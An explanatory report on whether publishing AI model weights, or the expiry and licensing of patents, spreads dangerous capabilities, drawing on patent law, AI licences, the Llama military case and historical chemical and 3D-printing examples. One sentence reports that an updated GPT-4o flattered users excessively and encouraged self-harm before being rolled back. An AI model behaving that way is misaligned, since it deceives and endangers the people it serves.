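# Does releasing model weights or the expiry of patents spread dangerous AI capabilities?

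## What are model weights, patents and licences, and what does each control?

AI capabilities diffuse when new actors, which may be people, groups, firms or states, gain an AI ability they lacked before. Most diffusion is harmless or welcome, as when a small clinic starts using a language model to draft its letters. The worry is about dangerous capabilities, meaning those that could materially help someone cause large-scale harm, especially through cyberattacks or biological or chemical weapons.

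Releasing a model's weights has quite different effects on who can do what than the expiry of a patent, because weights are a working product and a patent is a legal right. Weights are the numbers that a model learned in training, and once a developer publishes them, anyone can download them. When a patent expires, anyone may use the technique it covered. Either event might seem to spread a dangerous capability, since both end an exclusive hold on a technology.

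Dangerous AI capabilities are real enough to take seriously. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written by more than 100 experts, reviewed the evidence up to December 2025. It describes a competition in which an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, and reports that criminal groups and state-associated attackers were already using AI in their operations. The evidence is less direct for biological and chemical weapons. Several developers added extra safeguards (measures against misuse, such as trained refusals, filters and monitoring) to models they released in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop such weapons.

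Uplift is how much a tool raises an actor's chance of succeeding at a harmful task. Measuring it requires a comparison, usually with people who have the internet but no AI model. Marginal risk, which relies on the same comparison, is the extra harm expected from a release beyond what people could already cause without it.

### Weights, training and copying

A modern AI model is a neural network, made up of layers of simple processing units with connections between them. Each connection has a numerical strength called a weight. During training, an algorithm shows the model examples, checks its output and adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. After billions or trillions of examples, the weights hold what the model has learned.

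Training accounts for most of the expense of developing a model. The main stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers then use fine-tuning, which is further training that changes an existing model's behaviour at a small part of the original cost. They teach the model to refuse harmful requests during this later stage. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, including data, specialised staff and computing power.

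Running a trained model is called inference. A computer passes a user's request through the fixed weights and produces an answer, without repeating the training. This still takes chips and electricity, and more of both for "reasoning" models, which work through long intermediate steps before they answer.

Anyone who copies a model's weights avoids the expense of training it, because weights are a file and another copy takes only storage and bandwidth. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released for download in 2025 and which had over 3 million monthly downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. That figure doesn't represent 3 million people, because automatic processes download the same models repeatedly. For this reason, *Economies of Open Intelligence*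 (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) counted at most one download per user per day when it studied the site's download history. Even if the number of people is far lower than 3 million, many have obtained the model without paying to train it.

### What a release includes and leaves out

A closed model is one whose developer keeps the weights and lets others use the model only through a hosted service. That service may be an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests to the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whatever its licence terms.

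Closed and open models both vary in how much access they give outsiders. Bengio and colleagues describe a scale that starts with models no outsider can use, such as Google's Flamingo. It then moves to models available only through an app, and then to API access, which sometimes includes the option of fine-tuning the model on the developer's servers. All of these count as closed. The next step is downloadable weights, as with Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1. The most open releases add the training data and the full code, with or without restrictions on use.

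Journalists and companies often call downloadable models "open source", a term from software that implies that anyone can inspect, change and share all the essential parts. Most releases don't meet that standard. Meta has published the code for running its Llama models, for example, but not the code for training them. Developers release training data even less often. Longpre and colleagues found that the share of downloads that went to models with available training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025. In 2025, for the first time, people downloaded open-weight models without such data more often than truly open-source ones.

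The missing training code and data matter a good deal to scientists who want to know why a model behaves as it does, and to rivals who want to build the next one. As Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary*, nobody can reproduce a model from scratch without them. But the weights alone are enough to use the model or change its behaviour by fine-tuning. Withholding the data therefore prevents others from reproducing the model but does very little to limit the spread of its capabilities.

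A developer can release a closed model's weights later, but cannot take them back once they are public. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a defining feature of the risk. Casper and colleagues illustrate it with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and went back to the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, because its weights are public. Hosting sites can take a model down, which will stop many casual users, but copies on other people's machines will keep working.

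### Patents and the price of getting one

A patent gives an inventor an exclusive right to an invention for a limited time in exchange for disclosing it to the public. *Frequently Asked Questions* on patents, from the UN's World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), describes this as a right to stop others from commercially making, using, distributing, importing or selling the invention without the owner's consent. The owner has to watch for infringement and go to court over it. A patent applies only where it was granted, so an inventor with a patent only in Germany cannot use it against a factory in Brazil.

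A patent usually lasts 20 years from the date of filing. The TRIPS Agreement, which sets minimum intellectual property standards for members of the World Trade Organization, requires at least that long. Some countries allow an extension in specific cases to make up for time the owner lost waiting for official approval to sell a product.

A patented invention becomes public long before the patent expires. The application must describe the invention clearly and completely enough for a person with ordinary skill in the field to carry it out. Patent offices generally publish applications about 18 months after filing, though some countries wait until they grant the patent. The United States follows the 18-month rule with certain exceptions, according to a notice from its patent office, the USPTO. American and British law also allow the authorities to block publication of sensitive applications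 on national security grounds. *Who owns artificial intelligence?* (Calvin and Leung, 2020) reports that 5,792 US applications were under such secrecy orders in 2018.

Suppose a firm files for a patent on a new chemical process on 1 January 2027. The description becomes public around July 2028, and the patent expires in January 2047. For the eighteen and a half years in between, anyone can read how the process works, but the owner can sue commercial users wherever a patent is in force. Expiry removes the threat of a lawsuit but reveals nothing new, because the description was already public.

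### Trade secrets and licences

An inventor who dislikes that bargain can keep the invention as a trade secret instead. According to WIPO's *Frequently Asked Questions* on trade secrets, the information must be valuable because it is secret, only a limited group may know it, and the holder must take reasonable steps to keep it secret. A trade secret needs no registration, and its protection has no fixed term but ends once the information becomes public. The protection is weaker than a patent's in one respect, because it applies only against people who get the information dishonestly, for instance by spying or breaking a contract. A competitor who works out the same method independently, or learns it by taking apart a lawfully bought product, may use it freely.

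Firms often patent an invention but keep secret the know-how for exploiting it profitably, so part of what made the process work can stay inside the company after the patent expires.

AI developers do much the same. Calvin and Leung found that they combine patents, trade secrets and open-source licences. Microsoft, for example, held more US machine-learning patents than anyone else while sharing a good deal of its code. A closed model's weights fit the description of a trade secret well: they are valuable because rivals lack them, few people can access them, and companies work to guard them. A developer who publishes the weights cannot make them secret again.

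A licence is permission from the owner of a right to do something that the owner could otherwise forbid. A patent licence usually specifies a payment, a purpose, a territory and a period. Open-weight models also come with licences, some of which allow almost any use, while others prohibit certain uses. A person who breaks the terms may be liable in court, but the licence is separate from the model file, so breaking it does not stop the model from running.

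### Four requirements for a new actor

A new actor needs four things to use any technology: legal permission or a willingness to do without it, information about how the technology works, the skill to apply that information, and physical inputs such as raw materials, equipment, chips and power. The events described above change different items on that list.

| | Legal permission | Information | Skill | Physical inputs |
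|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patent publication | No change | Makes the method public | No change | No change |
| Patent expiry | Lifts the owner's veto in that country | No change | No change | No change |
| Licence | Grants it, on conditions | Only if know-how comes with it | Only if teaching comes with it | No change |
| Weight release | Depends on the licence attached | Supplies the finished model, rarely the recipe | Removes the need to know how to train one | Removes the cost of training, but not of running |

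A patent has to describe the invention well enough for a trained practitioner to follow. The description may be of little use to anyone else, partly because practitioners also rely on tacit knowledge, which is skill learned by practice that written instructions do not convey.

A weight release covers more of the table than anything else in it, but not all of it. Tse and colleagues, in a joint framework for the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese model developer Z.AI, note that serving and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and technical expertise. They conclude that at the frontier the risk of misuse is concentrated among well-resourced actors. That seems right for the largest models in their original form, but the barrier is not stable. Users can rent computing power in the cloud. Longpre and colleagues also document a growing layer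 of intermediaries who compress published models to run on cheaper hardware and share the results, so a new actor may never need to handle the original file.

Someone who has the model must also meet the same four requirements for the harmful act itself. For a cyberattack, the physical inputs are little more than a computer and an internet connection. Most would-be attackers lack skill, which a capable model may partly supply. Someone with perfect instructions for a biological weapon would still need materials, equipment and laboratory experience, and Bengio and colleagues found it difficult to assess how far such material barriers still hold people back.

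## Do patents, their expiry or licence terms keep AI from new actors?

Almost every leading language model, open or closed, is a transformer, a type of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017 and Google then patented. The patent is a good test of whether patents keep AI from new actors, because the industry grew around a design that one very rich company had a legal claim to.

### Google's patent on the transformer

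A transformer works on a sequence, such as the words of a sentence, and its central step is self-attention. For each position in the sequence, the network computes a list of numbers called a query and compares it with another list, called a key, at every position. It turns the results into shares that add up to one and uses them to mix the information from all positions. When processing the word "it", for example, the network can draw heavily on the noun "it" refers to. A transformer can process all the words of a training text at once, rather than one at a time as many older language networks did, so developers can spread the training over many chips.

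Eight Google researchers described the transformer design in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). They are also the inventors on US patent 10,452,978 and on a follow-up patent, *Attention-Based Sequence Transduction Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Gomez and colleagues, 2020), whose front page records much of the patents' history.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 23 May 2017 | Google files a provisional US application, which reserves its place in the queue |
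| 12 June 2017 | The researchers publish their paper |
| 23 May 2018 | Google files an international application |
| 28 June 2018 | Google files the US application that becomes patent 10,452,978 |
| 29 November 2018 | The application becomes public |
| 22 October 2019 | The US patent office grants the patent |
| May 2038 | Expected expiry |

Google filed the provisional application 20 days before the paper came out. The order mattered because many countries refuse to patent anything that was public before the filing. The application became public the usual 18 months after that first filing, when the paper had already been available for more than 17 months.

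The 20-year term runs from the filing of the international application, because a provisional application doesn't count towards it. The patent therefore expires on 23 May 2038, unless the patent office added days to make up for its own delays. It added none to the follow-up patent. Google also has to pay fees to keep the patent in force. Calvin and Leung listed the fees for a large company in 2020: $1,600, $3,600 and $7,400, at four-year intervals.

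A patent's claims, the numbered statements at the end that define the invention, determine what its owner can forbid. The main claim of patent 10,452,978 covers a system with an encoder, which uses self-attention to turn the input into lists of numbers, and a decoder, which uses those lists to produce the output. That describes a translation system well, but most chatbots use only a decoder, so on a plain reading they fall outside the claim. Patent Leaderboard's *Issued Patents All Time* lists a separate Google patent on "decoder-only" networks, dated January 2023.

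Google is not publicly known to have sued anyone over the transformer patent. That is consistent with the company's claim, reported by Calvin and Leung, that it holds its AI patents "defensively". A firm with a large portfolio can answer any lawsuit with one of its own, and a Google lawyer compared the result to mutually assured destruction. *Written Testimony of Ms. Laura Sheridan* (2023), given to a US Senate subcommittee by Google's head of patent policy, puts the company's total at more than 62,000 patents worldwide.

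The patent's expiry in 2038 will reveal nothing new, because the method has been public since June 2017. Universities teach it, and free software libraries implement it. Expiry would let a law-abiding company sell a product built on the claimed design without worrying that Google might one day demand royalties, and a buyer of that company would face one less legal risk. But this gain looks small. OpenAI released its first two GPT models before the US patent was in force, and Meta, Anthropic and DeepSeek built theirs while it was, so it is hard to name anyone the patent kept out.

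### Why developers keep their core methods secret

Developers publish much less about their best models than Google did in 2017. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size, training data and training method, citing competition and safety.

AI companies seldom patent their training methods. A company that patents a method has to publish it, and is then unlikely to catch anyone who copies it, because the copying would happen inside a rival's data centre and the finished model may not show which method was used. Crouch (2024), in *The Substance of OpenAI’s Patent Pledge?*, notes that many AI companies treat their training data, training settings and model designs as important trade secrets.

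Calvin and Leung write that the US Supreme Court's 2014 decision in *Alice v. CLS Bank* made broad software patents harder to get and enforce. Google, Amazon and Facebook had urged the court to make abstract ones harder to get, although all three were collecting software patents themselves.

According to PatentVest's *What Is OpenAI Actually Patenting?* (2026), many of OpenAI's patent filings cover features that a competitor can see and imitate, such as editing a document inside ChatGPT or operating a computer through a transparent overlay. In July 2026 PatentVest counted 69 OpenAI patent families, a family being the group of filings that protect one invention in different countries or forms. OpenAI filed 49 of these itself, none before mid-2022, and acquired the other 20 with two start-ups, the chip designer Rain and the database company Rockset. Anthropic had about 17 families and had filed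 only one of them itself.

PatentVest concludes that none of OpenAI's patents covers model architecture, pre-training or methods for making a model behave. That is somewhat too strong, because its own table has a group for training, scaling and safety, and PatentVest describes one patent on teaching a model to use a computer by watching videos. Still, most of the patents seem to fall outside these areas, though applications from the 18 months before the analysis were not yet public.

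Calvin and Leung report that Apple began letting its researchers publish in 2017 because its culture of secrecy had made it hard to recruit leading scientists. People also change jobs, and rivals make the same discoveries independently. Core methods can spread through publication, job changes and independent discovery, none of which depends on a patent expiring.

### OpenAI's patent pledge

On 11 October 2024 OpenAI pledged to "only use our patents defensively", provided the other party does not threaten or bring a claim against OpenAI, help anyone else do so, or "engage in activities that harm us or our users". The one-sentence pledge appears in OpenAI's *Our approach to patents* (2025), a page that now carries a later date.

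The last condition is the broadest. Crouch points out that OpenAI defines neither "defensively" nor "harm", and contrasts the pledge with IBM's 2005 pledge, which named 500 patents and was irrevocable. *OpenAI’s patent licensing “promise” is not what it seems* (2024), by the law firm MBHB, argues that a company could "harm" OpenAI just by competing with it, and that a statement on a website is not a contract, so OpenAI could withdraw the pledge at any time.

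A British case suggests that a pledge not to enforce patents has some legal force until it is revoked. The drug company Moderna pledged in October 2020 not to enforce its Covid-19 patents during the pandemic, and later sued Pfizer and BioNTech. According to the patent lawyers' association EPLAW, the judge held that the pledge amounted to consent, so Pfizer had not infringed while it was in effect. But Moderna was free to revoke it, and did so in March 2022. In *OpenAI’s patent pledge* (2025), Lenarczyk and Aboy apply the same reasoning to OpenAI and find that its pledge is hard for others to rely on because it has broad conditions about behaviour and no stated period. A cautious company could therefore feel fairly safe in Britain about its past use of OpenAI's patented technology, but not about future use.

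OpenAI's patent pledge makes almost no difference to who can build a capable model, because it covers only patents. Shubha Ghosh, a specialist in intellectual property law, observed in Syracuse University College of Law's *Professor Shubha Ghosh Discusses OpenAI’s Recent Patent Pledge* that OpenAI can still enforce its copyrights, trade secrets and contracts. Even if OpenAI gave up all its patents, a would-be competitor would still lack the weights and the training methods.

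### Lawsuits over model technology

Other patent owners have been less restrained than Google. In October 2025 an individual, Haden Christian Yonce, filed a patent suit in Delaware against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, according to GreyB's *Yonce v. Openai, LP*. The University of Tennessee's research foundation sued Anthropic in July 2026 over two patents on machine learning inspired by neuroscience. Reuters' *University of Tennessee sues Anthropic over neural network technology* (2026) calls this the first known patent case against Anthropic, but Yonce's came earlier.

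In the next suit, filed on 31 August 2026, Many Worlds 2T Innovations accuses OpenAI of infringing five patents, including some on core parts of how chatbots work. One covers search by comparing lists of numbers that represent the meaning of texts. Another covers settings that control how random a model's choice of the next word is. In *OpenAI Sued Over AI Patents Covering Retrieval, Personalization and Content Generation* (2026), IPWatchdog expects OpenAI to reply that these are abstract ideas and therefore not patentable. In November a Texas company sued Anthropic over patents on attention in AI training, according to Law360's *Anthropic Accused Of Infringing AI Attention Patents*.

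Patent suits may be more common over hardware. Between May and early December 2026, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) filed three patent suits against cloud companies, two against Microsoft and one against Amazon. The latest concerns an open-source chip design that Microsoft uses in its data centres, so publishing a design openly does not protect its users from someone else's patent. Lawyers quoted in *Should we expect a wave of AI patent cases?* (Robert, 2026) expect many more such cases and compare them to the litigation that followed the internet boom, Wi-Fi and smartphones.

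None of these plaintiffs is a leading AI developer, so the threat of a countersuit does little to deter them. The University of Tennessee and Many Worlds have each asked for money and an order to stop the infringement. American courts have granted such orders sparingly since 2006, when the Supreme Court ruled in *eBay v. MercExchange* that winning a patent case does not automatically entitle the owner to one. Owners who sell no competing product usually get money instead. A successful suit would therefore most likely lead a large AI company to pay royalties and keep using the technology.

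### Could patents slow dangerous work?

Some people have nevertheless proposed using patents for safety. A charity or government could file or buy patents on dangerous techniques and refuse to license them, or license them only to developers who accept safety conditions. Calvin and Leung suggest a patent pool, in which members would share their patents with one another and membership could be used to encourage ethical behaviour.

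There is a precedent in biology for using a patent licence to restrict how a technology is used. The Broad Institute, a research centre in Massachusetts, holds important patents on the gene-editing method CRISPR. When it licensed them to the seed company Monsanto in 2016, it prohibited certain uses, including gene drives, which push a genetic change through a wild population. Monsanto, an identifiable firm that wanted to do business lawfully, accepted the terms.

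AI is a less promising field for using patents to block dangerous techniques. Anyone who wants to patent such a technique has to be the first to invent it. The patent office will then publish the description, where the people the patent is meant to stop can read it, unless the government imposes a secrecy order. Buying existing patents avoids this problem, but researchers published many of the basic methods of modern AI without patenting them, and nobody can patent them now.

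A rival can also design around a patent by reaching the same result in a way that the claims don't cover. Developers avoided the main claim of Google's patent without trying to, when they dropped the encoder for technical reasons. If a rival does infringe, the owner may never find out, for the same reason that developers prefer to keep their training methods secret.

The law itself leaves large gaps:

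- **Territory.** An owner needs a separate patent in each country, and Google (2023) waited more than five years for its Canadian patent on the transformer.
- **Research.** Many European countries allow experiments on a patented invention without the owner's permission. The American exemption is much narrower.
- **Private use.** British law exempts acts that are both private and non-commercial, so a lone hobbyist may not be infringing at all.
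- **Governments.** The US government and its contractors may use any American patent, and the owner can only claim compensation.

A criminal group has even less to fear from a patent lawsuit, because its members already risk prison and the patent owner would have to identify them and find assets worth suing for. A foreign military laboratory can ignore such a lawsuit.

The best argument for using patents to slow AI is that law-abiding companies are usually the first to build the most capable models, so slowing them would also delay those who copy them later, even those who would never obey a court. This is reasonable, but under *eBay* a safety charity that sells no AI products would have a weak case for an order to stop, and would probably win royalties instead. It would also need to act fast, and patents can be slow to arrive. Google waited 29 months from its first filing to its US patent,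 and GPT-2 came out in that time.

### Licence terms on released weights

Developers who release weights can attach conditions without holding a patent. Their licences range from a few lines to long lists of forbidden uses.

| | MIT | Apache 2.0 | Llama licences | Responsible AI Licenses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example | DeepSeek-R1 | gpt-oss-120b | Llama 4 | BLOOM |
| Forbidden uses | None | None | Many, including military use and weapons development | A list that varies by licence |
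| Patents | No express permission | Express permission, which a user loses by suing over patents in the work | A user who sues Meta, claiming that Llama infringes, loses the licence | Often similar to Apache |
| Duties when sharing | Keep the notice | Keep the notices and mark changes | Pass on the licence and credit Llama | Impose the same use restrictions on the next user |

The MIT licence lets people do almost anything with the material as long as they keep the copyright notice. Apache 2.0 is nearly as permissive but more explicit about patents. Anyone who contributes to the work and holds a patent that the contribution would infringe gives users permission to use that patent. A company can therefore build on gpt-oss-120b without worrying that OpenAI will later sue it over patents in the model, which is firmer protection than OpenAI's pledge. Neither licence forbids harmful uses, so someone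 who uses DeepSeek-R1 to write malware may be committing a crime but isn't breaching its licence.

Meta's Llama licences have two main kinds of restriction. Under the commercial restriction, a company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out needs separate permission from Meta. The acceptable use policy, in recent versions, forbids military applications, malicious code, and work on chemical or biological weapons, which are the dangers that worry critics of open release.

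Researchers created Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL) to combine open access with limits on use. One covers BLOOM, a language model that an international group of researchers released in 2022, and forbids, among other things, using the model to give medical advice or to predict whether a person will commit a crime. Anyone who passes the model on, or shares a modified version, must bind the next user to the same restrictions. The licence for the image generator Stable Diffusion also reserves a right to restrict misuse "remotely or otherwise". The developer might be able to do this on a hosted service, but has no technical means of restricting a file on someone else's computer.

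### Llama and the Chinese military

In November 2024, Reuters reported that six Chinese researchers had breached Meta's terms by building a military tool, ChatBIT, on an early version of Llama with 13 billion weights. Two of the three institutions involved belonged to the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army. The researchers had fine-tuned the model on about 100,000 records of military dialogue, and wanted it to gather intelligence and help with operational decisions. Reuters also found a paper by two researchers at a Chinese state aviation company with military links, who had used Llama 2 in work on electronic warfare.

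Meta replied that any use by the Chinese military was unauthorised and against its policy. It could do little more, because enforcing the licence would have meant suing a Chinese military institute, proving a loss and collecting the damages, and winning would not have deleted any copies of the model. There is no public sign that Meta tried. Within days it announced that American defence agencies and their contractors could use Llama, which showed that Meta could waive the ban on military use for anyone it chose.

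ChatBIT was probably not very dangerous. A Meta executive called 100,000 records a drop in the ocean compared with the trillions of words used to train such models, and although the researchers said that ChatBIT outperformed some rivals, nobody has shown that the army deployed it. Chinese companies had also released capable models of their own by then, so the military researchers had alternatives. The case is better evidence about enforcement, because the licence did not prevent the use and the public found out only because the researchers published papers about it. A group that wanted to hide the same work could have published nothing.

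### Who can enforce a licence?

Licences for ordinary open-source software can be enforced through copyright law. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), an American appeals court held that someone who breaks the conditions of such a licence can be liable for copyright infringement, even if the software was free. This applies even to people who never signed anything, because copying the program without permission is itself unlawful.

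Many lawyers doubt that anyone holds a copyright in model weights, because US copyright law protects what a human author creates, and an automatic training process produces the weights. If nobody holds one, a user may not need the developer's permission to copy the file, and the licence can work only as a contract. Even a contract claim might fail, because US copyright law sometimes overrides state contract law when a contract tries to create rights similar to copyright. Some of the same doubts apply to terms of service that forbid distillation.

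A contract binds only those who agreed to it. Someone who clicks "accept" on Meta's download page has probably agreed, but someone who gets the same file from a stranger may not have. RAIL licences require people who share the model to pass on the restrictions, but this fails as soon as one person in the chain ignores it. Usually only the developer can sue under the licence. A victim of misuse has no rights under it, and a government can enforce a restriction only if it has written it into law.

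By late 2024 no developer had sought damages or a court order against anyone for breaking a model's terms of use, although some had suspended accounts. The terms do influence established companies, which are the least likely to build a weapon, because their lawyers read the terms before a product launch and their customers ask about compliance.

In the journal *Science* in 2023, Schmit, Doerr and Wagner proposed a way to make enforcement more likely, called Copyleft AI with Trusted Enforcement, or CAITE. Copyleft licences, which come from open-source software, require anyone who shares a modified version of a work to use the same licence. Under CAITE, developers would release models and data on copyleft terms that forbid unethical uses, and give a single trusted body the right to enforce those terms.

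That body would act somewhat like a patent troll, a firm that makes money by suing over patents instead of using them. Undark's *To Ingrain AI Ethics, We Should Get Creative About Copyrights* (2023) describes it as a "troll for good" that would collect fines, publish guidance, reward whistleblowers and recall harmful models. *How to troll for good*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, presents speed as the scheme's main attraction, since it needs no new legislation.

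CAITE would solve one problem that the Llama case exposed, which is that Meta had little to gain from suing over a military chatbot. A body set up to enforce licences would have both a reason and a budget to sue. Victims could also report misuse to someone with the power to act. But the scheme depends on the same uncertain rights as any other licence on weights. If copyright does not cover the weights, the copyleft terms cannot reliably bind each new user. The enforcement body also could not recall copies that people had already downloaded.

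Developers would also have to adopt CAITE voluntarily. Those who now choose MIT or Apache terms do so partly because customers like them, and CAITE could not apply to models they have already released. Copyleft can even promote wider release. In *The Case for Contextual Copyleft*, Shanklin, Hine and colleagues (2025) propose extending copyleft from open-source training data to the generative models trained on it. A developer who used such data would then have to share the model openly, whether or not that was safe.

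## What happened when patents on chemical and industrial processes lapsed or were seized?

After the First World War, American firms gained the use of seized German chemical patents, but they needed most of a decade to build on them because the patents left out much of what German chemists knew. Cheap 3D printers spread quickly after a key patent expired in 2009, though hobbyists were already building them. In 1974, Britain published a patent application on making nerve agents. The danger came from the publication rather than from a patent expiring.

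### Seized German chemical patents

Before World War I, German firms dominated synthetic organic chemistry, the manufacture of dyes, drugs and other carbon compounds. They received 70% of the US patents on synthetic organic compounds between 1900 and 1910. In October 1917 Congress passed the Trading with the Enemy Act, which let American firms use enemy-owned patents if doing so helped the war effort. A week before the armistice in November 1918, Congress confiscated the patents.

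The government took more than 4,500 chemical patents, and the new Chemical Foundation began licensing them in 1919. Any genuine American firm could apply on equal terms, according to the Cato Institute's *Does Compulsory Licensing Discourage Invention*. Firms licensed 727 of the chemical patents, mostly by 1922. The patents were already public, so the seizure gave these firms permission to use the inventions but no new information. This makes the case a good test of the effect of permission alone.

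Moser and Voena (2012), in *Compulsory Licensing*, measured how licensing seized patents affected American invention. They collected 128,953 US patents from 1875 to 1939 and sorted them into the patent office's 7,248 narrow categories of organic chemistry. In 336 of these, an American firm had licensed at least one seized patent. Moser and Voena compared the change in patenting by American inventors in those categories with the change in the rest. Tariffs and better scientific training affected both groups, so neither could easily explain a difference between them.

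American inventors produced at least 0.15 more patents a year in each licensed category, compared with an average of 0.62 across all categories after the war. Moser and Voena put the gain at about 20%. They found no effect among French inventors, who could not get the licences. But when they left out the categories that the patent office uses only for cross-reference, the gain fell to about 8% and they could no longer rule out chance, although each additional licence still had a clear effect.

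The gain first became statistically significant in patents granted in 1927, and the full effect began in 1931. The patent office took about three years to grant a patent, so inventors had applied for the 1931 patents in about 1928, six to nine years after most of the licences were issued. Moser and Voena attribute the delay largely to the time firms needed to learn how to make the German products.

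The firms' early attempts support that explanation. Du Pont's first batches of indigo, a blue dye, came out green. Another firm, Winthrop, acquired Bayer's American machinery as well as its patents, but could not work out how to make the 63 drugs it was supposed to sell. The American authorities had jailed or deported the German supervisors, and nobody else knew how to run the machines.

Gaps in the patents also made German processes harder to copy. The German company BASF had left critical information out of its patent on the Haber-Bosch process for making ammonia, and American firms took nearly a decade to replicate it. In *Patents, patriotism, and skilled in the art*, the historian Steen (2001) studies a lawsuit in which the US government tried to undo the sale of the German patents to the Chemical Foundation, which it thought had paid far too little. Because the dispute was about what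 the patents were worth, it raised the question of whether they told a trained chemist enough to use them, as the law required. Drawing on Steen's work, Moser and Voena report that in 1923 Louis Freedman, a chemist with degrees from Yale and Columbia, tried to make a gout drug from the confiscated patents and failed.

The chemist's failure in the courtroom dispute is consistent with what happened at Du Pont and Winthrop, though it would prove little on its own. Du Pont tried to get the missing skill from people who had it. In 1916 it paid a British firm, Levinstein, to share what it knew about making indigo, some of which came from a confiscated German plant in Britain. In the early 1920s it also hired chemists away from the German dye industry. Even with Levinstein's help, Du Pont needed several years to make indigo successfully.

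The German patents had still limited what firms could learn, because a firm that cannot lawfully make a product gets little practice at making it. Du Pont's record suggests that this mattered. Each licence it held in a category was associated with about four times as many additional Du Pont patents as a licence held by another firm. Moser and Voena caution that Du Pont chose which patents to license, so the licences may not have caused all of the difference. Their study measured new inventions, which only indirectly show how well firms could copy the old ones.

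### The 3D-printing patent that expired in 2009

Fused deposition modelling (FDM) is a 3D printing method that builds objects in layers by pushing melted plastic through a heated nozzle. Scott Crump, co-founder of the American company Stratasys, applied for a patent on it in 1989, and the patent expired in October 2009.

Prices fell steeply over the following years, though accounts differ on how far:

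- Finnegan (2013), a law firm, described a drop from thousands of dollars to hundreds.
- Futurism's *A Host of Soon-to-be-Expired Patents are Set to Revolutionize 3D Printing* puts it at over $10,000 to less than $1,000.
- *Laser Sintering 3D Printing May Now Take Off* compares a typical price of about $25,000 before the expiry with $1,375 for a printer from the start-up MakerBot about five years after it.

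These figures probably overstate the patent's effect, because the earlier prices were for industrial machines and the later ones for simpler hobby printers. Still, many observers credited the expiry with creating the home market. The patent blog IPcopy lists the McKinsey Global Institute, *The Economist* and Quartz among them.

The main evidence against that view is RepRap, a project to design a cheap printer that could make many of its own parts. Adrian Bowyer, an engineer at the University of Bath in England, conceived it as early as 2004, and his team published the designs for anyone to use. By January 2009, according to Wittystore's *3D Printing Origins*, people could buy a printer as a kit. MakerBot began selling kits that spring, also before the patent expired. The founders of Ultimaker, a Dutch competitor, began by running workshops where people tried to build RepRap printers, according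 to *The Maker Movement Unmade*.

RepRap's followers knew about the patent. In old forum posts that 3D Printing Industry republished, one follower asks whether a company selling kits in Europe was infringing it, and whether moving there would help. Another replies that there "isn't really a way around that one" and that it will expire in October 2009. So the patent worried people who wanted to sell printers, but it did not stop hobbyists from designing and building them. MakerBot's founders may also have been willing to start early because they could see the legal risk would soon end.

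Stereolithography, an older form of 3D printing, hardens liquid plastic with light. Its original patent expired around 2004, but no comparable boom in home printers followed. FDM machines were much easier to build cheaply, and by 2009 RepRap had produced a free design that companies could adapt. The expiry of the FDM patent probably sped up the growth of a business whose technology was ready, by making it safer to invest in printer companies and sell printers openly, but it would have done far less without RepRap.

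Expiry also frees only the version of a technology that the old patent describes. Finnegan gives the example of Alexander Graham Bell's telephone patent, which expired in the 1800s. Anyone could then make Bell's telephone, but inventors had patented many improvements to it.

Cheap printers soon raised concerns about printed guns. In May 2013, a Texas group called Defense Distributed published the design files for the Liberator, a pistol made almost entirely of printed plastic. People downloaded the files about 100,000 times in two days. The US State Department then had the group take them down, but copies remained on other sites.

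The group had made the gun on a second-hand industrial printer from Stratasys, the company that had owned the FDM patent, so it could have made it even if the patent had still been in force. The expiry may have mattered more for the people who downloaded the files, since more of them could afford a printer.

### The nerve agent papers

In January 1975 the *Sunday Times* reported that the British patent for VX, a nerve agent and one of the most poisonous chemical weapons ever made, had been declassified and that anyone could read it. Within about a week the Ministry of Defence had removed the information from the Patent Office's files, according to The Press' *Cabled Briefs* (1975).

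The defence minister William Rodgers disputed part of this story, telling Parliament that Britain had never patented VX itself (Hansard, *Declassification Procedures*, 1975). In 1962 it had applied for a patent on improvements in making the wider group of chemicals to which VX belongs, and had kept the application secret because some of them had military uses. By 1973 much about these agents was widely known, partly because governments had disclosed information while working towards a ban on chemical weapons. Officials saw no reason to keep the application secret any longer, and it became public in February 1974.

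Their reasoning was an early argument about marginal risk, since it rested on what people could already find out. But Rodgers's answer is incomplete, because the Western countries had agreed in 1971 to disclose what VX was, while the application concerned how to make such chemicals. Someone may know what a substance is without being able to make it, so officials needed to ask whether the manufacturing details were also public.

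The information was harder to withdraw than to release. Hansard's *Patent Office* (1978) records that by late 1978 the British papers had been off the open shelves for over three years, but the British Library had also had to withdraw equivalent foreign patents and alert other libraries that held them. In Hansard's *Nerve Gases* (1979), an MP was still asking for tighter controls. The minister responsible for libraries replied that these raised a problem of censorship and could harm science and industry.

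No one in these exchanges identified anyone who had used the papers to make a weapon, and the German patents show that even a trained chemist may learn little from a patent. The case is therefore weak evidence about how much such a document helps an attacker, but it shows that a patent application can create a risk from the day it becomes public.

### Secrecy orders

The United States tries to keep dangerous patent applications from being published by issuing secrecy orders. It first issued them during the First World War, and the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 extended the practice into peacetime.

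The House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980) describes a case that shows the reason for such orders most clearly. The US Navy had developed a paint that let its ships stay at sea for 18 months without losing speed. A Navy patent lawyer testified in 1950 that he could give anyone a barrel of it and defy them to copy it within a reasonable time, but the patent application was "a book which tells the complete story".

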